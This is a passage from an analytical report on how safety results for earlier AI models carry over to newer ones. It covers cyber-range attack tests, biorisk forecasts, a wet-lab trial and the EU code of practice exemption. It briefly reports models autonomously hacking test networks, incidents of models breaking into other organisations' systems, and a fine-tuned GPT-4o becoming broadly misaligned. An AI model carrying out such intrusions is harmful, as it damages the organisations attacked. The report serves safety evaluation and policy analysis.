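| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two models had the same success rate, so a comparison of success rates alone would not show the 61% fall in median cost.

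The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login details or internet connection, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The institute plans to test attacks from that starting point separately from attacks that begin outside the network.

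These conditions weaken the result as evidence about attacks on real companies. They matter less for comparing the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed.

### How small gains can end a run of failures

Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row, and a model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the attack is *p*<sup>20</sup>.

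| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1% |
| 90% | About 12% |
| 98% | About 67% |

A tester who gave the 80% model ten runs would probably see ten failures. The 90% model is much better, but it would still fail all ten about 27% of the time. A successor that reached 98% per step would succeed in most of its runs. That gain per step is no larger than the last one, but a tester who recorded only passes and failures would have had little warning that most runs would now succeed.

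The same thing can happen with no gain in skill. Suppose each try at a step works half the time, and the model notices when it has failed and can try again. With three tries per step, it completes 87.5% of steps and 7% of 20-step attacks. With six tries, it completes 98.4% of steps and 73% of attacks.

A reference model's failure may partly reflect how much its testers were willing to spend. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Thesis9 relays the institute's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) similarly treats the company's own test results as a lower bound, because longer runs or extra training might bring out more capability. If a successor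 is cheaper to run, an attacker can also afford more tries with it.

### What a few failed runs rule out

If a model's true success rate is *r*, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>, which is still 5% when *r* is about 26%. By the usual statistical standard, ten failures in ten runs are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about once in four attempts. Such a model would still be useful to an attacker who can make four attempts.

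To rule out a success rate of 1% or more by the same standard, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A large developer could easily afford this for a hazard it considers severe, though it would also need many copies of the network and someone to check the results. But more runs don't help if they all use the same poor prompt or small budget.

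GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors really did differ on this task, and bad luck is not a good explanation for the gap. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78%. If Sol had about as many runs as the others, its true rate could have been well above zero but not close to 78%.

### Do the steps explain what happened?

The arithmetic shows that sudden success doesn't require a sudden gain in skill, but the evidence is mixed on whether these models improved gradually.

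As a rough check, suppose Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and stopped at its first failure. To average 16 steps, it would need a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and it would then finish about 22% of its runs. It finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time under these assumptions. The April version of Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs, which under the same assumptions implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step and an average of 18 steps. Its actual average was 22.

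With only ten runs each, neither mismatch is large enough to reject the simple model. But we would expect both if a few later steps were much harder than the rest, so that many runs got fairly far and then stalled. Something similar happened on Cooling Tower, where the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so its ability in the industrial ones remained unknown.

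If a single hard step is holding a model back, its average success per step is a poor guide to its successor, because the successor only has to learn that step. On Zero Energy, the institute saw both Astra models behave in a way it had not seen before on its ranges. They treated the network as a research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. If GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do this, it lacked an ability that the task required, and an accumulation of small improvements explains little of the difference between the models.

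Tests with more levels of difficulty show a less dramatic change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on several sets of tasks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attack workflows (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware: hard | 17% | 39% |
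| Real software and hardware: elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already do a fair amount, and GPT-6 Astra's success rates below the elite level were 2 to 4.5 times as high. This fits the idea that broad gains produced a complete success once the task was long enough. But Sol did no better on the easy tasks than on the hard ones, which is odd if difficulty limited it. Perhaps it lacked something that all three levels required.

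The institute could help settle this by publishing where each of Sol's runs on Zero Energy ended. If they ended in many different places, small failures probably accumulated. If they all ended at the same obstacle, one missing ability is the better explanation.

The institute's tests also can't show whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't keep planning through a long attack, as The Decoder points out. If planning was the problem, a developer could make the next model much more dangerous by training it to handle long office or software projects, without teaching it anything new about hacking. Removing cyberattack material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would then give less protection.

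### Forecasting from successive models

Extrapolating a trend from several earlier models at least allows for the next one being better. The institute does this with *time horizons*. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the earlier estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the later one 5.9-fold. Newer models then exceeded the projections. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well that they exhausted the institute's test environment and left it uncertain whether reliable forecasts were possible. Once a model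 can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test no longer shows the limit of its ability.

A time horizon can be used to forecast success on a long attack only under the strong assumption that the model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of expert work. On that assumption, a hypothetical model with an 80% horizon of one hour would complete a 20-hour attack, about the length of The Last Ones, 0.8<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 1%. Each doubling of the horizon halves the exponent, so three doublings raise the success rate to 11%, then 33%, then 57%. Those doublings take 24 months on the November estimate and 14 months on the February one.

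A steady trend can predict a fairly abrupt change from failure to success, which a record of failed attacks cannot. But the predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time, and the institute's estimate of the doubling time nearly halved in three months. Even the institute's staff, who know these tests as well as anyone, were surprised by Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

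Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the first of the surprising models. It finds that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Sceptics had already pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it should not reassure forecasters, because it means two companies had moved ahead of the earlier trend at about the same time.

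A seven-month lead is a serious problem for any rule that allows for a fixed amount of progress between tests, as Google's safety buffer does. Suppose a developer runs full tests every six months and leaves room for six months of ordinary progress. If a model on the trend line passes, and the one released six months later is seven months ahead of trend, ability has risen by thirteen months' worth of ordinary progress, more than twice what the buffer covers.

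Epoch AI's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws also matters for choosing which trend to extend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the models as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI saw this as an opportunity for defenders that might narrow as attacking ability improved. A forecast based on finding flaws would have missed improvements in exploiting them, which make the models dangerous.

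Extrapolating from one group of models to another is harder still. The Decoder reports that openly available models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute, which measured this gap, warns against concluding that an open model will match Mythos Preview's results seven months after it, because the gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

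### OpenAI's changing classifications

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattack, "High" and "Critical". The company's ratings changed quickly during 2026.

| Model | Date | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | High, below Critical |
| Astra, before release | August | Critical not ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical |
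| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Critical |

GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, so its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, did not have them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model. Carrying over a High rating from one model to the next is a precaution, much like how Anthropic treated its later Claude models on known biological weapons.

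The July finding that GPT-5.6 was *below* Critical was more fragile because it depended on the models failing. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could find flaws and produce parts of an exploit, but they couldn't complete an attack on a hardened target without help. In August, OpenAI announced that early results for Astra, the next model, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security before release. This seems the right way to handle a predecessor's failure, because OpenAI reopened the question as soon as it had some direct evidence, without waiting for the new model to complete an attack.

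A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. The institute regards its Zero Energy results as support for OpenAI's rating, particularly by the second route. Nobody was defending the test network, so it was arguably not fully hardened, but OpenAI had reached the same rating with its own tests, and this objection would be a poor reason to choose weaker safeguards.

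The model names would have been a bad guide to risk. In July "Sol" was the name of OpenAI's flagship, but by November it belonged to the cheaper of two new models. Someone who assumed that the cheaper model was safer, or that one Sol was much like another, would have expected GPT-6.2 Sol to be rated below Critical, but OpenAI gave it the same rating as GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's safeguards changed along with the ratings. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on risky cyber help and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Even if the new safeguards stopped the same share of attacks as the old ones, the attacks that got through could do more damage, because GPT-6.2 Astra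 can complete an attack that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

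## Biological risk: expert expectations and tests of older models

New models beat Zero Energy faster than its builders had expected, and biologists had a similar surprise in 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists when AI would match a top team of virologists at working out why an experiment had failed. The median answer was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could do it by April 2025.

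### What the experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience of both laboratory biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that most experts expected these advances between 2030 and 2040.

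The hypothetical comparison between models and virologists used the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its multiple-choice questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. This knowledge could help either beneficial or harmful research, but the test leaves out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent model, reports 279 questions in the test and excludes 172 of them because they require an image.

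Time reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and o3 scored 43.8%. The experts' forecasts were about a harder comparison, with the best of five teams instead of the average individual, and o3 matched that team too.

So the median forecast was wrong by at least five years, and a government that had planned around it would have prepared far too late. The experts may have been remembering weaker models, but the published results don't separate that explanation from others. One reason is that the institute tested the teams only after the survey, so respondents had to guess how well both the virologists and the models would do.

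Suppose a respondent thought that models scored 35% and would gain 10 points a year. If she expected the best team to score 80%, she would forecast that models would match it in four and a half years. If the team actually scored 45%, models improving at that rate would match it in one year. Her forecast could be badly wrong because she overestimated the team, even though she was right about the models.

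Other forecasters did better that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Those respondents were roughly junior AI professionals, who probably follow new models more closely than biologists do. This fits the idea that the biologists' impressions were out of date, but the two groups also predicted different things. A better check would show the latest models' scores to half of a group of biologists, ask the whole group for forecasts, and compare the two halves.

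### Judging a model from a few answers

A biologist who tries a chatbot sees a handful of answers and has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of guess in an early experiment, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it, so the researchers used software to find pairs that changed people's minds. The researchers collected almost 19,000 responses.

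Next they trained a small language model to predict people's revised estimates, and compared its predictions with eight models' actual answers. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *b* be the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The score for one question is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where α sets the weight given to wrong answers. They averaged this over many questions and divided by the highest possible score. GPT-4 scored highest when α was 1, at 0.569, but lowest when α was 99, at 0.379. The higher value suits a person who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

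The evidence that GPT-4 was worse is weak, because at that setting all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores depend almost entirely on the wrong answers, and they imply that people gave a wrong answer slightly more than a 60% chance of being right, whichever model had produced it. The models are also long out of date, but the experiment shows how poorly people predicted where a model would fail. In one case, Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar of income people spend, which made participants more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

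That inference would have worked for a person, because people usually learn arithmetic before economics. Language models learn from text in no such order, so they can have an advanced skill without the simpler ones that normally come with it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people still judge AI by what humans find difficult. They take a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence of the AI's overall ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

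The same problem affects exams. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a test designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A virologist who scores 44% on the virology test can almost certainly use a pipette and recognise a contaminated dish, but a model with the same score might be little help to a beginner with either task.

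Biologists could therefore underestimate a model's ability to troubleshoot an experiment because it miscounts the cells in a photograph. They could also overestimate how much it would help someone in the lab because it outscores virologists on a test.

First impressions also seem to change slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but people carried their expectations from one to the next. If they ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they typically began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher.

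Within each task, people revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would require. For example, a person might expect 50% accuracy as firmly as if they had already seen five right answers out of ten. If they then saw nine right out of ten, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to 14 out of 20, or 70%, but at half that rate it would reach only 60%. Experts who treated successive models this way would fall behind when models improved quickly. But nobody in the experiment had to judge a new version of the AI, so the result makes it more plausible that experts' impressions were out of date without establishing it.

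### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Results from older models can also make people too relaxed about a new one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus and other materials were harmless.

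The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants had to find their own protocols and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
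|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which five people achieved without AI and four with it. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, which had scored about twice as high as the average virologist on the virology test. AI helps beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

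The AI group did have a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having made several such comparisons.

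They then combined all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to narrow this down. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It found no significant difference, but that doesn't mean the models gave no help.

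Experts had expected much more from the AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%. If memories of weak models generally led experts to underestimate AI, the virologists should have guessed too low. Perhaps they had already heard about the high score on the virology test and assumed that a model that did so well would be a good teacher.

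This second panel also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had by then passed the test that the first panel's experts associated with a risk of 1.5%. The questions and respondents differed somewhat, but the panel evidently didn't treat o3's score as a reason to multiply the risk by five. After learning the trial results, it lowered its median estimate to 0.2%.

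### Applying the trial to a model of late 2026

The result carries over to a current model only if newer models still can't fix whatever held the beginners back in 2025. Clumsiness and poor sterile technique might be such problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that beginners needed to watch someone do the work.

But the models also made mistakes, particularly in assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Based on the reported success rates, about 14 people in the AI group produced virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells. Only four completed all three core tasks, so about ten were missing only the DNA step. If a newer model had got that step right for all ten, the group's success rate would have risen from 5% to 18%, even if no one had become better at growing cells or producing virus. Better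 advice on this one task could therefore have changed the main result considerably, though 18% is an upper bound because some of the ten may have failed for other reasons.

The way people use AI would also have to stay the same. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so extra use alone may not help much. But newer systems can do more of the work themselves, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from leading models or from models combined with extra tools.

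Other features of the trial make its relevance harder to judge. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified the DNA task, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training in biology, or a partner. The trial also gives no direct evidence about people with laboratory experience, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

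The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the 2025 laboratory trial, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped design and run it. But the companies' published decisions about newer models are based mainly on their own tests, as when Anthropic kept its safeguards against known biological weapons on Claude Haiku 5.5. Using the trial to justify removing such safeguards would require strong evidence that newer models give beginners no more help than the models tested in the trial.

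Repeating the trial with current models would provide some evidence. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are close to the 2025 result and could be too low, as the forecasts for the virology test were. A repeat of the same size would reveal a very large improvement but not a small one. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,700 to distinguish 7% from 5%.

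Tracking progress through each step would be more practical, because it also shows improvement among people who don't finish. Researchers could include a third group that uses the mid-2025 models, if these are still available. They could then compare the old and new models in the same laboratory, with the same tasks and kind of participant.

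## The EU code of practice: a legal test of similarity

Google and Anthropic wrote their own rules for when an older model's safety results apply to a newer one. Both have also signed a European Union code of practice that contains a similar, public test. The test sets out what a provider (a company that puts a model on the market) must show before treating a new model as no riskier than an old one, and which duties it can then skip.

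### Who has to follow it

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm caused by these models' abilities. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, and the rest must show it another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

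That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the provider fully assesses it and writes a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Appendix 2 reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider compares the two models on one risk at a time, so it has to name the risk first, as Goodman's objection to vague similarity would suggest.

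### The conditions in Appendix 2

To serve as a safe reference model, the older model must meet three conditions. First, it must have gone on the market before 10 July 2025, or it must have been through the full process, the provider must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Second, the provider must know the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards well enough. The code presumes this for a provider's own models, and for another company's model only if the provider has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the model's risk unacceptable.

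The provider then compares the new model with the reference:

- It must not foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick, mostly automated tests). The provider can disregard a small gain in ability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
- There must be no known difference, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk is higher.

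The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. These conditions are close to Hesse's requirements for a good analogy.

### What the provider can skip

| Duty | Normal rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required unless the provider can't find a qualified evaluator | Not required |
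| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| New Model Report every six months | Required for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

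Most other duties remain, including reporting serious incidents and sending the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain how both models meet the conditions. The chapter does not explicitly exempt providers from running their own tests. It does let them avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and a company could try to stretch this to cover a new model. On a strict reading, though, the exemption mainly removes outside scrutiny, whereas Google carried over results in place of some of its own tests.

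If the reference model no longer qualifies as one, the provider has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it. Otherwise, the provider must do everything it skipped for those models. Google released four Flash models between May and August 2026, so six months can be longer than a model's time as the newest in its line. Another rule may require faster action. A serious incident involving a "similar model" is a reason to update a Model Report within a reasonable time, so a provider that relies on a model's similarity to an older one must also take account of serious incidents involving the older model.

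### A smaller model with a new tool

Suppose a provider has fully assessed a model called Oak, which reads and writes text. It now wants to release Hazel, which is smaller and cheaper but comes with a tool that lets it operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

| Test | Oak | Hazel without the tool | Hazel with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (index) | 70 | 58 | 58 |
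| Virology questions | 45% | 33% | 33% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 60% | 51% | 51% |
| Short hacking challenges | 20% | 14% | 31% |

If the provider tested Hazel without its tool, Hazel would score lower on everything and seem to pass easily. But the code's general standards for evaluation require the provider to run the benchmarks with the model set up as people are expected to use it, including its tools. With the tool, Hazel solves more hacking challenges than Oak, and the 11-point gain is hard to call immaterial.

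Hazel would probably fail for cyberattack even without that result. With Oak, an attacker had to carry out each step by hand, but Hazel could work through a network by itself, which is a new scenario. The tool is also a relevant known difference, since the code lists both computer use and access to tools as possible sources of systemic risk. Similar reasoning applies to loss of control, because Hazel can act without a person carrying out each step. For manipulation, the provider would have to consider whether Hazel could run large numbers of social media accounts.

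Biological weapons are the only risk for which Hazel might qualify. Its virology score is well below Oak's, and the provider could argue that using a computer adds little to what a user can already do. The provider would have to check this, because Hazel might be able to order materials or operate design software. If the argument were correct, Hazel would need outside evaluators for three risks but not for biology. The code is less clear about whether Hazel would need a public summary. The exemption from six-monthly reports explicitly depends on qualifying for *every* risk, but the exemption from public summaries doesn't state this condition.

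The provider couldn't avoid the problem by releasing Hazel without the tool and adding it a month later. The code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require a new Model Report. When the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### Which conditions track the causes of risk

The scenario condition is the best of these, because it makes the provider work out how the harm would happen. The condition on known differences is nearly as good and resembles Bartha's rule against critical differences. Its weakness is that it counts only known differences, so a provider that studies its new model closely will find more of them, and may take on more duties, than one that doesn't. The code partly offsets this by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

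The benchmark condition tracks risk better when the benchmarks measure something close to the hazard. It also depends on the assumption that a higher score means more danger, which is reasonable for hacking skill but not for a tendency such as deference.

Random variation in scores also makes the test hard to apply. Suppose two models are equally capable and a provider runs five independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model will score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time, so a strict rule of "no higher on any test" would reject almost every equally capable model. The code therefore allows a negligible margin of error, but it also requires a safety margin, which makes the test stricter. If each model answers 200 questions and gets about 60% right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points. To be 95% confident that the new model isn't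 better, the provider would need it to score about 8 points lower, though giving both models the same questions usually reduces this figure. The code doesn't specify a margin, so one provider could accept a tie while another could require an 8-point gap.

Two of the conditions for reference models depend on surface features. A release date before July 2025 doesn't make a model safe. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and it would meet the date condition, although the provider would also need to have no reasonable grounds for thinking the model's risk unacceptable. This problem matters less each year, because a model no more capable than one from early 2025 is now weak. The presumption that a company knows its own models well is also generous, since OpenAI had trained every version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 update still surprised it.

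### For and against the exemption

In *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, uses Anthropic's product line to explain the purpose of the clause. In his example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, so most of the work goes into Opus. Evaluating three models for four risks would require 12 outside evaluations without the exemption, but could require as few as four with it. The code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and it allows for the possibility that providers may not find any qualified evaluators. Using the few available evaluators on the strongest model is sensible if the smaller models really are weaker versions of it.

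Campos also calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". The provider decides whether a model fits it and doesn't need the AI Office's approval first. The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release, but sometimes up to 15 business days later, so any check is likely to come after people have started using the model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

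The more serious problem is that the exemption removes the checks most likely to reveal a mistaken claim. A provider that wrongly decides its new model is similar, whether through carelessness or an honest oversight, need not hire outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary that might raise suspicion. The AI Office could find out how often providers make this mistake by arranging full outside evaluations of a few exempted models each year.

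The text also does not make clear whether a model that used the exemption can later serve as a reference. If it can, small gains could add up over a series of models, as they can under Anthropic's current policy, until the newest was much more capable than the only one outsiders had tested. US medical device law has had to deal with such chains. The AI Office could prevent them, as Anthropic's old rule did, by accepting as references only models that completed the process without exemptions.

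The code uses a looser comparison for a separate exemption from its security requirements. It does not require a provider to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. But the text refers to capabilities in general, not to each risk, so it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at hacking. Moonshot's filtered Kimi model shows that such a mismatch is possible.

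### Enforcement in 2026

No company seems to have announced that it has used the Appendix 2 exemption, and the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on it. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses it, since a company that qualifies doesn't have to publish a summary. Companies have had help preparing to use it, such as an example safety framework from METR (2025) that includes a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". The AI Office may also have advised companies privately, since the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the year before enforcement began.

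The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

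Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on the Commission's questions to the two companies after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, listed external evaluation, which the exemption removes, among the subjects. Nothing public suggests that either company had relied on Appendix 2. But a model could lose its standing as a reference model if incidents like these gave reasonable grounds for thinking its risk unacceptable.

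### Other legal tests of likeness

The AI Act also uses a comparison to decide which models carry these duties. Systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. But the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fixed threshold that Campos describes as roughly the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In effect, the law compares each new model's training compute with that of an old model. The experts behind the chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested updating it or adding measures of capability. A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a company can estimate compute before it has a finished model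 to test.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit is 10<sup>25</sup>. The rule decides who has the legal duties, and a high limit spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary work. But the limit is a poor guide to whether the modified model still behaves like the original. Betley's team made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on about 6,000 examples, which would use a tiny fraction of that limit.

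California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that retraining counts towards the total. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore cross the threshold after 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> more. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would probably have seen no need for a new report on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

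## Medical devices: approval by equivalence to an earlier device

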